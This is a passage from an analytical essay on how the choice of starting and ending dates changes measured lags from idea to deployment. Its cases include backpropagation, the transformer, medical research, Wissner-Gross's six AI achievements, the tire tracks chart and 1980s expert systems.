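Searching harder for precursors can greatly lengthen the measured lag. Suppose an idea became well known 20 years before it reached the market, and its precursors are scattered at random over the 40 years before it became well known. A historian who finds one precursor will, on average, date the origin to 20 years before the idea became well known. With three precursors, the earliest will be 30 years before on average, and with nine it will be 36. (For *n* precursors, the average is 40 × *n*/(*n* + 1) years.) The measured lag therefore grows from 20 years with no search to 40, 50 and then 56, although nothing about the technology has changed.

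People spend those hours on methods that succeeded, and hardly anyone looks for earlier versions of a method that failed. Inventors, their students and sometimes their compatriots want credit for a famous method, so they search for earlier versions of it, as Galushkin's defender did.

Critics can move an idea's date later by rejecting a precursor, as Schmidhuber did when he ruled that the chain rule alone is not backpropagation. Without a search for precursors, the usual date is often too late. One cause is what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing whoever had it first. Casual histories of backpropagation begin in 1986 for roughly this reason. Careful research corrects that error by dating the algorithm to 1970.

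Forecasts go wrong because nobody can do the same research on the next idea. Its precursors may already be in print, but people will look for them only after it succeeds. So the forecaster takes a past lag measured from a long-forgotten precursor and applies it to an idea that appears to start today, which will make the predicted deployment date too late. A consistent forecaster would assume that the next idea also has an unnoticed precursor, as Byrnes suggested it might.

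### Is the transformer from 1991 or 2017?

Most people date the transformer to 2017, when Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*. Schmidhuber dates the first variant to his own 1991 work. They disagree over whether a model without softmax, a small arithmetic step that the 1991 variant lacks, counts as a transformer.

A transformer moves information between words by *attention*. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a *key*, a *value* and a *query*. To work out how much one word should draw on another, it multiplies the first word's query by the other word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

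Suppose two earlier words have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 10 and 20. The current word's query is (3, 1), so it matches the earlier words with strengths 3 and 1. The simplest way to combine the values, called *linear* attention, is to multiply each by its strength and add: 3 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 50. The network can get the same result without keeping the separate words. It multiplies each value by its key as the word arrives and keeps only the running total, here (10, 20). Multiplying that total by the query gives 50 again.

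The running total acts as a set of connection weights that changes with every word. In a March 1991 technical report, Schmidhuber described a network that learned by backpropagation to change the weights of a second network in this way. It used the same products as the example, though Schmidhuber had other names for the keys and values.

To combine the values, the 2017 design instead raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each strength and divides each result by their total, which turns strengths of 3 and 1 into shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20, or about 11.2. The real design also scales the strengths down first. The shares always add up to one, and a strong match leaves little share for weak ones, so the network can pick a single word out of thousands. But the shortcut no longer works, so the network has to keep every earlier key and value, and the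 amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

Schmidhuber argues that the 1991 system is a transformer with linear attention and without the division step. He, Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie set out the equivalence in 2021. He also points out that he was already writing about learning "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. Some recent large language models use linear attention layers to handle long texts.

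There are good reasons not to date the transformer to 1991. Schmidhuber's system from that year was labeled a "linear transformer" only in retrospect, since the name dates from 2020, when other researchers proposed a less computationally demanding variant of the 2017 design. Schmidhuber tested his system on small artificial problems. The Google team came to their design through machine translation, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to an older kind of network in 2014. The team showed that attention could replace the older network altogether. This let them train on all the words of a sentence at once, and they set a translation record after a few days of training on eight graphics chips. A reader of the 1991 report could have built a linear attention layer but not the 2017 system, so the 1991 work counts as a close anticipation on Merton's scale.

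Sorted by dating rule, the dispute looks smaller:

| Dating rule | Event | Year | Years to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement, linear form | Schmidhuber's technical report | 1991 | 31 |
| First statement, full design | *Attention Is All You Need* | 2017 | 5 |
| First use of attention for translation | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | 2014 | 8 |
| First working demonstration of the full design | Translation record | 2017 | 5 |
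| First wide uptake | Many groups adapt Google's BERT, a transformer for text | about 2019 | 3 |

Only one row gives a lag of more than eight years, and its figure is 31. That figure is relevant to someone who wants to know how long useful mathematics can take to find an application, though the delay was partly a wait for hardware. At the pace Schmidhuber gives for 1970 to 1985, computing would have become about 160,000 times cheaper between 1991 and 2017. For a forecaster looking at a new design that has just set a record, five years is the better estimate.

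### How medicine met the same problem

Health policy papers often repeat that medical evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that had measured such lags and found that few were comparable.

Three of the studies arrived at 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. Balas and Boren counted from original research to its use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations, which took 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the remaining three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for a drug to get from discovery to the market. Because these intervals differ, the agreement between the studies doesn't confirm the figure. Morris and colleagues suggest that they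 may agree because citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits the lags that anyone can measure.

Balas and Boren's figure is also weakly supported. They added up the lags for separate phases, taking each from a single study. One of those studies found a lag of 6 to 13 years for its phase, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

Studies of American drugs show how the choice of starting point affects the measured lag. One study found a lag of 7.5 years from the start of clinical testing to approval. Another found 11.5 years from the first synthesis of the chemical to approval. A third measured from the research that made the drug possible to the drug's arrival on the market, and found lags of 11 to 67 years, with an average of 28. The samples differ, so dating does not explain all of the gap, but approval and market arrival are close together, and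 the lags are longer for earlier starting points, as one would expect.

The longest lag in the review is 306 years, for the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. The figure comes from a 1976 study by Comroe and Dripps, who took the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945 and worked backward to the research behind them. Their method inherently back-dates ideas because it starts from a celebrated success and traces earlier research as far back as possible. Another study, which worked backward from highly cited papers, found that the middle half of its lags between first description and first specific use spanned 221 years, a spread too wide for an average to summarize well.

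These choices affect estimates of the financial return on research. A British study of heart research assumed a lag of 17 years and put the yearly return from better health at 9%. With a lag of 10 years the return would be 13%, and with 25 years it would be 6%.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to make seven case studies comparable by dating them all with the same rule. They concede that the choice of starting point is "to some extent arbitrary" and has a major effect on the total lag. Their count starts when someone defines a clear treatment and selects it for testing, which for a drug means the first synthesis with the intention of using it for the condition in question. It ends when a national effort to introduce the treatment in the UK begins. This starting point is close to an idea's first use for the purpose, and it would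 date backpropagation from Werbos or Galushkin instead of Linnainmaa.

Under this rule, the lags ranged from 18 years, for a service that treats schizophrenia early, to 49 years, for cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The two drugs took 20 and 23 years. All the lags are longer than 17 years, partly because Hanney and colleagues followed each treatment from start to finish, while some earlier studies averaged over the papers that a guideline cites.

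The lag for smoking research was hard to measure even with a rule. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence that smoking harms health, and a widespread advertising ban came 54 years after it. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking. Each of these is a reasonable lag for research on smoking, and the longest is about twice the shortest.

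To address this, they measured the time between 11 events that usually leave a dated record, rather than relying on one overall figure. These events include the funding proposal, the first patient recruited, the main publication, the patent and the first routine use. AI has similar dated events, such as the first paper, the first public code, the first record on a named test and the first paying customer. People who disagree about when an idea was born can still agree on the number of years between any two of these events.

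## How far does an average AI lag move when the dates are changed?

AI has a figure similar to the 17-year lag in medical research. It comes from *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay that the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross wrote for the website Edge in 2016. He took six of the most publicised AI achievements of the previous thirty years and worked out the age of the key algorithm and key dataset behind each. On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old, while the dataset, meaning the collection of examples that a system learns from or consults, was less than three years old. He suggested that a lack of data might have limited AI more than a lack of ideas.

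Other writers took up this argument. Quanto (2016), a pseudonymous blogger on automated trading, opened a summary of the same title with both averages. Freethink's later article *There are no new ideas in AI* applies the argument to large language models and credits all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data. The 18-year average matters most to the lag argument because it looks like a direct measurement of premise 2.

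### The six cases

| Achievement | Key algorithm | Lag in years | Key dataset | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) from web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
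| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites, 2010 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human level at classifying objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images, 2010 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind matches humans at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games, 2013 | 2 |

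A *hidden Markov model* uses the sounds in a recording to infer the most likely hidden sequence behind them, such as the speaker's words. *NegaScout* searches quickly through chess moves and replies. *Statistical machine translation* learns from existing translations which words and phrases tend to correspond. A *mixture of experts* combines several specialised models and learns how much weight to give each one. A *convolutional neural network* looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. *Q-learning* learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring.

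The six algorithm lags total 109 years, an average of 18.2. The six dataset lags total 16 years, an average of 2.7. Wissner-Gross's "about six times faster" comes from rounding these averages to 18 and 3 before dividing. Without the rounding, the ratio is 6.8.

With only six cases, moving one date by six years moves the average by one year. If the six were a random sample of AI achievements, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 12 to 24 years. But they are not a random sample, and the interval is also calculated as if every date were correct.

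All six algorithms in the table date from 1983 to 1992, while the achievements are spread over 21 years, so the lags mostly get longer from top to bottom. Someone making the same list in 2006 would have had only the first three cases, with an average lag of 13.7 years.

### Earlier and later origins

The next table dates the algorithms twice more, using the usual attributions. The early column gives the date of an older precursor if one has substantial support. The late column gives the date of the version the winning system ran, if that version has its own well-known paper. Otherwise, each column keeps Wissner-Gross's date.

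| Achievement | Wissner-Gross's lag | Lag from an early origin | Lag from a late origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1994 | 10 | 28 (1966, Baum and Petrie's mathematics of hidden Markov models) | 10 (same date) |
| Chess, 1997 | 14 | 47 (1950, Shannon's paper on computer chess) | 14 (same date) |
| Translation, 2005 | 17 | 56 (1949, Weaver's memo on translation) | 2 (2003, translation by phrases) |
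| *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 20 (same date) | 20 (same date) |
| Images, 2014 | 25 | 34 (1980, Fukushima's Neocognitron) | 0 (2014, the Inception design) |
| Atari, 2015 | 23 | 26 (1989, Watkins's thesis) | 2 (2013, the deep Q-network) |
| **Total** | **109** | **211** | **48** |
| **Average** | **18.2** | **35.2** | **8.0** |

So the same six achievements can give an average lag of 8, 18 or 35 years. The 8-year average, which uses late dates, could be lower still. Deep Blue also relied on singular extensions, a 1988 technique for searching deeper when one move is clearly better than the rest, and IBM's team published Watson's overall design in 2010. Using those dates cuts the chess lag to 9 years and the *Jeopardy!* lag to 1, which lowers the total to 24 years and the average to 4.

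The early column includes some weak candidates. In his memo, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed treating a foreign text as a coded message and using statistics to break the code. This anticipated the later method, but nobody could have built a translation system from it. Replacing the memo's date with Wissner-Gross's date of 1988 lowers the early average from 35.2 to 28.7 years. Claude Shannon's paper is a much better candidate. It explained how a computer could score chess positions and work backward from each side's best replies, and people were writing chess programs on that plan within a few years.

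The late column has the opposite problem. Google's researchers described the Inception design in the same paper as GoogLeNet's contest result, so that lag was bound to be zero. Counting this way mostly measures how quickly a team publishes a design once it works, which doesn't help anyone estimate how long a new idea will take to reach that stage.

Wissner-Gross's dates don't follow a single rule, though they look like a reasonable compromise. NegaScout refines a search method from the 1950s, whereas the 1989 network is close to the founding work on its method. Researchers were already using hidden Markov models for speech in the mid-1970s, so 1984 is also a late date. If he had dated chess from Shannon and kept his other dates, his average would have been 23.7 years.

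### One rule for algorithms and datasets

The sixfold ratio also depends on inconsistent dating. Wissner-Gross counts the algorithms from publication, but he doesn't always count the datasets from their first release. He describes Watson's documents as "updated one year prior" and Google's web pages as "gathered the same year". Wikipedia began in 2001, so counting from its first release makes Watson's dataset lag 10 years instead of 1. Google began indexing the web in 1998, which makes the translation lag 7 years instead of 0. The six dataset lags are then 3, 6, 7, 10, 4 and 2 years. Their average doubles to 5.3 years, which halves the ratio to 3.4.

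He could fairly reply that Wikipedia had only a few thousand articles in its first months and would have been useless to Watson. Dating a dataset by the version used is sensible when its size matters. The same reasoning applies to algorithms, because nobody in 1989 had a 22-layer network like GoogLeNet. Dating both datasets and algorithms by the version used means taking the algorithm dates from the late column above, which gives a ratio of 3.0.

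| Dating rule | Average algorithm lag | Average dataset lag | Ratio | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross's mixture | 18.2 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 15.5 |
| First release for both | 18.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| Version used for both | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The last column gives the gap because, unlike the ratio, it does not depend on the endpoint. Suppose each technology matured ten years after its famous achievement. Both of Wissner-Gross's averages would rise by ten years, to 28.2 and 12.7, and the ratio would fall from 6.8 to 2.2. The gap would still be 15.5 years, since it is the time between the algorithm's date and the dataset's date. The gap is therefore the better figure for comparing algorithms with datasets.

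### Was data the bottleneck?

The order of events depends less on the choice of dates than the ratio does. Dated by first release, the algorithm is older than the dataset in all six cases. Dated by the version used, it is older in four cases, the same age for Atari, and four years younger for GoogLeNet. This is decent evidence that a long time can pass between a method's publication and its first famous use.

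A short lag between a dataset and a breakthrough is weaker evidence that the method was waiting for data. Whichever ingredient arrives last will look like the bottleneck, and fast hardware arrived late too. Deep Blue, for example, ran on chess chips designed by its own team. Teams also build datasets for tasks they think are nearly within reach. Researchers made the Arcade Learning Environment to test learning programs on Atari games, so its short lag may only mean that they timed it well. Wissner-Gross wrote that datasets "might have been limiting factors", and he accepted that people also had to adapt old algorithms to the hardware of the day.

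Algorithms also improved. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied more than a hundred computer vision models from the previous decade and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. At that rate, the improvements in the two years between AlexNet and GoogLeNet were equivalent to about six times as much computing power. Measuring a 25-year lag from 1989 treats all of this work as waiting time.

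Wissner-Gross also thought the algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines to pass standard human examinations within a few years, if people trained them on the right data. Language models now pass such examinations easily, but they are transformers, an architecture introduced a year after his essay.

GPT-3 can serve as a seventh case. OpenAI released it, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, three years after the transformer was introduced. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2008. If the dataset is dated by its first release, its lag is 12 years and the algorithm's is 3, the reverse of Wissner-Gross's pattern. If the dataset is dated by its newest pages, from 2019, its lag is 1 year and the pattern holds. Adding GPT-3 to the first-release row changes the average algorithm lag to 16.0 years, the average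 dataset lag to 6.3 years, and their ratio to 2.5.

### From famous achievements to billion-dollar industries

All six of Wissner-Gross's endpoints are publicised feats, which can be far from mature products. IBM, for example, retired Deep Blue after the match. The speech endpoint is doubtful even as a feat. Wissner-Gross says computers reached human level at *spontaneous* speech in 1994, but he describes the dataset as spoken newspaper articles, and speech read aloud is much easier to recognise. According to a University of Sheffield chronology of speech technology, Microsoft's Xuedong Huang claimed parity with humans in August 2017. With that endpoint, the lag from 1984 is 33 years instead of 10, which raises the six-case average from 18.2 years to 22.

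The best-known attempt to trace computing research to its commercial results is a chart nicknamed "tire tracks" for its appearance, which the US National Research Council first published in 1995. The Computing Research Association's *Talking Points for the CSTB Tire Tracks Chart* (2015) explains that each field has three parallel lines on a timeline. One shows university research, another shows industry research, and the third starts at the first product and changes colour when the field becomes a billion-dollar business. The 1995 chart had nine fields, such as computer graphics, networking and workstations, and the 2003 version had 19.

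People usually summarise the chart as "10 to 15 years", but they use different end points. The National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995) counts to commercial success and predicts that the process will keep taking 10 to 15 years, which is premise 3 of the lag argument. The Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) gives the same figure for the time until new kinds of product appear. Lazowska, a member of the committee that wrote the 1995 report, counts to a billion-dollar industry in the lecture slides *The IT Innovation Ecosystem* (2004).

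| Put forward by | Start | Endpoint | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1995 | Initial research on a major new idea | Commercial success | At least 10 years, "more often 15" |
| National Research Council, 2003 | Fundamental research | New product categories | 10 to 15 years |
| National Research Council, 2003 | First concept | Successful market | Decades, in every case on the chart |
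| Lazowska | Idea | Billion-dollar industry | 10 to 15 years |
| Computing Research Association | Earliest research | First product | More than 15 years in a number of cases |

A first product and a billion-dollar industry can't both typically take 10 to 15 years from the same start, unless sales reach $1 billion almost immediately. The lag also depends heavily on the revenue threshold. In a blog post about the chart, the computer scientist Mark Hill noted that personal computers passed $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s, so raising the threshold tenfold adds more than 15 years to their lag. For some fields, the lag to $10 billion could not yet be measured when Hill wrote in 2016. Robotics, for example, had reached only the lower threshold.

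Most of the examples in the 2003 report have lags longer than 15 years. Algorithms for shading three-dimensional images date from the 1960s and reached consumer products in the 1990s, though more powerful machines had them earlier. Work on speech recognition "began in earnest in the early 1970s", according to the National Research Council, and led in 1997 to a successful product that let personal computers recognise continuous speech. That lag is about 25 years, compared with Wissner-Gross's 10 for the same technology. Only three of the extra years come from the later endpoint, and the rest come from starting in the early 1970s instead of 1984.

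The way committees chose the fields is another reason for caution. The 12 members of the National Research Council's 1995 committee drew on their own knowledge and on outside experts. The committee for the Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) was told to measure major new capabilities by the emergence of billion-dollar industries. The chart therefore leaves out ideas that failed, as does Wissner-Gross's list. The committees acknowledged this, describing the examples as "illustrative rather than exhaustive" in 2003, and the National Academies called the 2012 chart "incomplete and symbolic".

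Successful fields can be missing too. Lazowska listed seven that the 1995 committee did not foresee, among them the World Wide Web, data mining and speech recognition. The starting dates are also hard to check because reports before 2012 did not preserve the documentation for the developments on the chart, according to a footnote in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). At least one starting date has changed. Hill reported that a 2016 correction moved the start of the research behind microprocessors back to 1965, six years before the microprocessor was invented.

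The chart's purpose may have encouraged early starting dates. Its makers wanted to show how much the computing industry owes to publicly funded research, and supporters of that funding took the chart to Congress. A long lag helps their case, because few companies will pay for research that takes ten years to earn anything. People still make this argument. The Computing Community Consortium reported in June 2025 that Beth Mynatt, who chaired the 2020 committee, had used the tire tracks chart in a keynote speech on federal funding. Making this case gives people a reason to look for early university work behind every industry, though that doesn't make the dates wrong.

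By 2020 the National Academies committee was more cautious about giving a typical figure. It wrote that the time from basic research to commercial impact "varies widely" and that it is hard to tell in advance which research will have an impact quickly. One of its examples of slow impact was deep learning, which it traced to 1960s work on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. That implies a lag of about 50 years, longer than the count from Linnainmaa's thesis to AlexNet.

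## Were expert systems a dead end?

Wissner-Gross's six cases and the tire tracks chart both leave out ideas that failed. Correcting for this requires a list of failures, and it is unclear whether expert systems belong on it. Companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s, many of the early systems fell out of use, and AI research moved on to programs that learn from examples. But businesses still run software of this kind, and people who judged expert systems in 1983, 1987 and the mid-1990s reached quite different verdicts.

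### How an expert system works

An expert system has three parts. The *knowledge base* is a list of if-then rules. The *working memory* holds the facts of the current case. The *inference engine* is a general program that looks for a rule whose "if" part matches the facts, carries out the "then" part, and repeats until no more rules apply.

Suppose a computer manufacturer checks its orders with three rules:

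1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order has a disk controller and the cabinet has no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order has two cabinets, add a cable to connect them.

A customer orders a disk drive and enough other parts to fill the cabinet. Rule 1 adds a controller. There is no slot for it, so rule 2 adds a second cabinet, and rule 3 then adds a cable, which a salesperson might well have forgotten. The engine gets from the disk drive to the cable by chaining these rules, without any rule that links the two directly.

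This is *forward chaining*, which goes from the facts to what follows from them. *Backward chaining* starts from a possible conclusion, such as "this order needs a connecting cable". The engine finds a rule that would establish it (rule 3), then looks for a rule that would establish what rule 3 requires, and so on until it reaches facts in the order or questions for the user.

Since the rules are separate from the engine, the manufacturer can add a rule without rewriting the program. But suppose a new disk drive has its controller built in. Rule 1 adds a separate controller anyway, and the customer gets a controller, a cabinet and a cable they don't need. This tendency to fail just outside the cases the rule writers had in mind is called *brittleness*. To fix the mistake, someone has to notice it, add an exception to rule 1, and check that the exception doesn't break any other rule. That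 takes a minute with three rules, but some real systems had thousands.

It isn't always clear which programs count as expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems* that a payroll program also contains expert knowledge, about accounting and taxes. In the mid-1990s, O'Keefe and Preece's *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* used the broader name and set three conditions for it: an identifiable knowledge base, reasoning that is partly qualitative, and steps whose order is not fixed in advance. Some programs written in ordinary programming languages meet these conditions, while some made of if-then rules do not.

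### From Stanford to Digital Equipment

LIMSWiki's *Expert system* dates the idea to around 1965, when Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University began working on it. Their DENDRAL program identified unknown organic molecules. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed infectious diseases by backward chaining, but it never went into routine use in hospitals. Feigenbaum held that such programs get their power from the knowledge they contain, not from any particular method of reasoning.

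The best-known commercial success was at Digital Equipment Corporation, whose VAX computers came in many combinations of parts. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program to turn customers' requirements into complete specifications. In December 1978 John McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon University visited the company. Their contact there wasn't convinced enough to fund a full system, so they offered to build a simple prototype within a few months. Digital began using the resulting program, first called R1 and later XCON, in 1980.

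*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. Digital claimed about $40 million a year. Any such figure depends on a guess about how many mistakes staff would have made without the program, and Digital had spent many millions developing it. Still, Digital probably wouldn't have used XCON for 80,000 orders if it didn't work.

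The lag from 1965 to 1980 is 15 years. Hayes-Roth's *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems* also gives 15 years for the move from laboratory curiosity to commercial interest. Hayes-Roth worked for Teknowledge, which sold the technology, but the figure agrees with the dates.

Advice to businesses changed quickly during the boom. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which did research on computing for British companies, considered expert systems primitive. It recommended that for the next two or three years most organisations build only small experimental ones, mainly to learn from them. Four years later it described expert systems as a major step forward, already in use in many business sectors, and warned that companies had limited time to gain an advantage from them (Butler Cox Foundation, 1987).

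### The decline

Nobody knows how many expert systems companies used. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. The real number was probably higher, because companies kept many systems secret. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, this secrecy made an accurate count impossible. But *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports a survey which found that British organisations made very little use of the technology, often for routine work. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also surveyed British users and found that the projects in operation were relatively simple.

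Around 1990 the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over three years, although most of their computing departments were still sceptical. But Gill traced by telephone a large subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. The rest had mostly fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Forecasters had expected the expert systems market to reach $4 billion, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that.

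In 1986 Robert O'Keefe and two colleagues hoped that expert systems might become as fundamental to operational research, the mathematical study of management decisions, as linear programming. About a decade later, in the paper with Preece, he called that hope naive. By then interest had fallen and then partly recovered, helped by a management fashion for redesigning business processes.

### Costly rules and narrow subjects

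The main complaint against expert systems was that it was hard to get knowledge into them and keep it correct. MYCIN worked well once its rules were complete, but the rules were hard to set up, and a doctor who disagreed with a diagnosis had trouble finding the rule responsible. Researchers therefore built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help doctors correct its rules. XCON eventually needed an expensive rewrite.

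Nokia had similar trouble. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, looked back at eight systems they had helped develop at the company's research centre. One of them, RFT, was meant to collect design rules for radio circuits from experienced engineers and pass them on to beginners. Building a prototype was relatively easy, but keeping the rules up to date was hard. Another, CabCon, designed cables. Its rules could not generate enough different structures, and users found its designs clumsy to correct by hand. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that if-then rules are a poor way to represent engineering knowledge, which is easier to express as objects and formulas. Rules were better suited to legal conditions, such as the terms of a loan.

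These drawbacks matter much more if the goal is general intelligence. Bobrow and colleagues distinguished a "low road" of narrow systems such as DENDRAL from a "high road" of systems meant to span several domains. Narrow systems need separate rules for each subject, and a rule about disk controllers doesn't help diagnose meningitis. A general system would also need the common sense that experts never think to mention. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand in 1984 and, about four decades later, has not produced general intelligence. Neural networks avoid most of this work because they learn from examples.

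That is good evidence that hand-written rules alone won't lead to general intelligence, but weaker evidence against using rules as one component. O'Keefe and Preece described systems in which a neural network sorts the data and an expert system then reasons about the results. Engineers can connect language models to rule-based programs in much the same way.

### What survived

Gill's explanation for the abandoned systems makes the technology look better than the survival rate does. According to Gill, most had not fallen short of their technical or economic objectives. They disappeared because users didn't accept them, developers left, priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from development to maintenance. The last reason is partly technical, since rules that are hard to maintain make that move harder. But a program dropped after its developer left may still have worked.

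By the mid-1990s O'Keefe and Preece could name five kinds of task that suited expert systems:

- making the easy decisions in a long series, such as loan applications, and passing the hard ones to a person
- giving simple advice to people like repair staff and auditors
- finding good approximate solutions to problems such as production scheduling
- choosing the parts for a made-to-order product, as XCON did
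- criticising a design or plan that a user has drawn up

By then, many engineering companies had built their own configuration systems. Expert systems were also expected to help executives make big decisions, but that use had mostly failed because users wanted to control how they made the decision and looked for ways around programs that imposed a structure on them.

Some expert systems also survived under other names. O'Keefe and Preece noticed that the makers of Crystal, first sold as a tool for building expert systems, had begun to market it as a rule-based programming language. The word "expert" never appeared in the documentation for a leading rival. Today the usual name is *business rule engine*. Banks and insurers use engines such as Drools to apply their lending and claims policies, and programmers still maintain CLIPS, a rule-based tool that NASA created in 1985. Someone who searched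 only for products called expert systems would miss nearly all of these tools.

The Nokia study is often a source for the claim that expert systems lasted. This was the position of its eight systems in about 2002:

| System | Job | Lifetime | Status in about 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | 1986 onward | Continued by a spin-off company |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | 1986 onward | Probably still in use at a Finnish bank |
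| RFT | Designing radio circuits | 1987 onward | Only the graphical interface still in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | 1987 onward | Passed to another company, probably still in use |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | 1990 onward | In use |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | 1988–1992 | Ended |
| CabCon | Designing cables | 1989–1996 | Ended after limited, mainly experimental use |
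| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | 1990–1997 | Ended as the fixed-line exchange business shrank |

Five of the eight systems lasted more than ten years, whereas only about a third of Gill's were still thriving after five. Nurminen and colleagues chose the most influential and widely used systems from their group, so a high survival rate is unsurprising. This makes the sample a poor basis for estimating how many systems live long, though it is a good one for learning what long-lived systems have in common.

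The rules did worse than the systems. MATIAS, with a few thousand if-then rules, was the only deployed system of the eight that used such rules successfully. The surviving part of RFT was its screen for drawing circuits, and Nokia Planner's users mostly ignored its automatic scheduling and moved tasks around by hand. Nurminen and colleagues thought that graphical interfaces might be one of the most valuable long-term results of the 1980s AI boom. The study contains several long-lived expert systems if the term covers any program with an identifiable body of knowledge, but only one if it requires if-then rules, and Nurminen and colleagues weren't sure that system was still in use.

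### Which goal counts?

Much of the disagreement about expert systems comes from using different endpoints. Counting from 1965:

| Endpoint | Reached? | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use at a large company | Yes, by 1980 with XCON | 15 |
| Use in many business sectors | Yes, by 1987 according to Butler Cox | 22 |
| General intelligence | No | None yet |

Expert systems were a success as useful software, though a smaller one than investors had expected. They have so far been a dead end as a complete route to general intelligence. Their 15-year lag from idea to deployment is much shorter than the 26 years between Linnainmaa's thesis and the first bank cheque readers.

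A forecaster has to use the same standard for every idea on the list. It would be wrong to count neural networks as a success because banks used them to read cheques and expert systems as a failure because they never became generally intelligent. If the endpoint is AGI by Bouchard's demanding definition, neither idea has a completed lag.

### A census in 1985

Expert systems appear in one of the best-known attempts to measure how slowly software ideas spread. In "Software Technology Maturation" (1985), Samuel Redwine and William Riddle examined case studies of Unix, structured programming, compilers and other technologies, with expert systems under the heading of knowledge-based systems. They placed each one on a scale of six phases, which Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes roughly as follows:

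1. *Basic research* lasts until someone has a key idea or states the problem clearly.
2. *Concept formulation* lasts until a paper or demonstration presents a clear solution.
3. *Development and extension* covers the first trials, up to a version that people can use.
4. *Internal enhancement and exploration* is when the developers apply it to real problems.
5. *External enhancement and exploration* is when people outside the development group do the same.
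6. *Popularisation* is when a production-quality version spreads, with milestones at 40% and 70% of the relevant community.

Redwine and Riddle concluded that a technology takes 15 to 20 years to be ready for popularisation. The fastest case took 11 years, the slowest took 23, and the average was 17. That average matches the usual figure for medicine and is close to Wissner-Gross's 18 for AI, but the three figures use very different start and end points.

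Even the starting point is uncertain. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, counts the slowest case from concept formulation, while Locklear counts it from basic research, one phase earlier. Pfleeger also thought Redwine and Riddle's definition of "technology" was imprecise because it included standards and processes as well as products.

Of the 14 cases that Locklear lists, six had reached popularisation by 1985, including Unix in 1982 and compiler construction in 1975. Five were in phase 5, two were in phase 3, and only knowledge-based systems were in phase 4.

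That placement is debatable. XCON had begun at Carnegie Mellon and was already handling Digital's orders, which sounds more like phase 5, and Butler Cox's 1987 description clearly fits phase 5. Either way, knowledge-based systems had not reached popularisation 20 years after their 1965 start. They had already taken longer than the 17-year average, with an unknown number of years to go. Unless Redwine and Riddle estimated the missing dates, only the six finished cases could contribute a complete lag to that average.

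Redwine and Riddle were more cautious than many people who quote their figure. They said they had too few cases to establish a normal time, and that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others. Their caution is a reason to doubt premise 3 of the lag argument.

### Neural networks at the same dates

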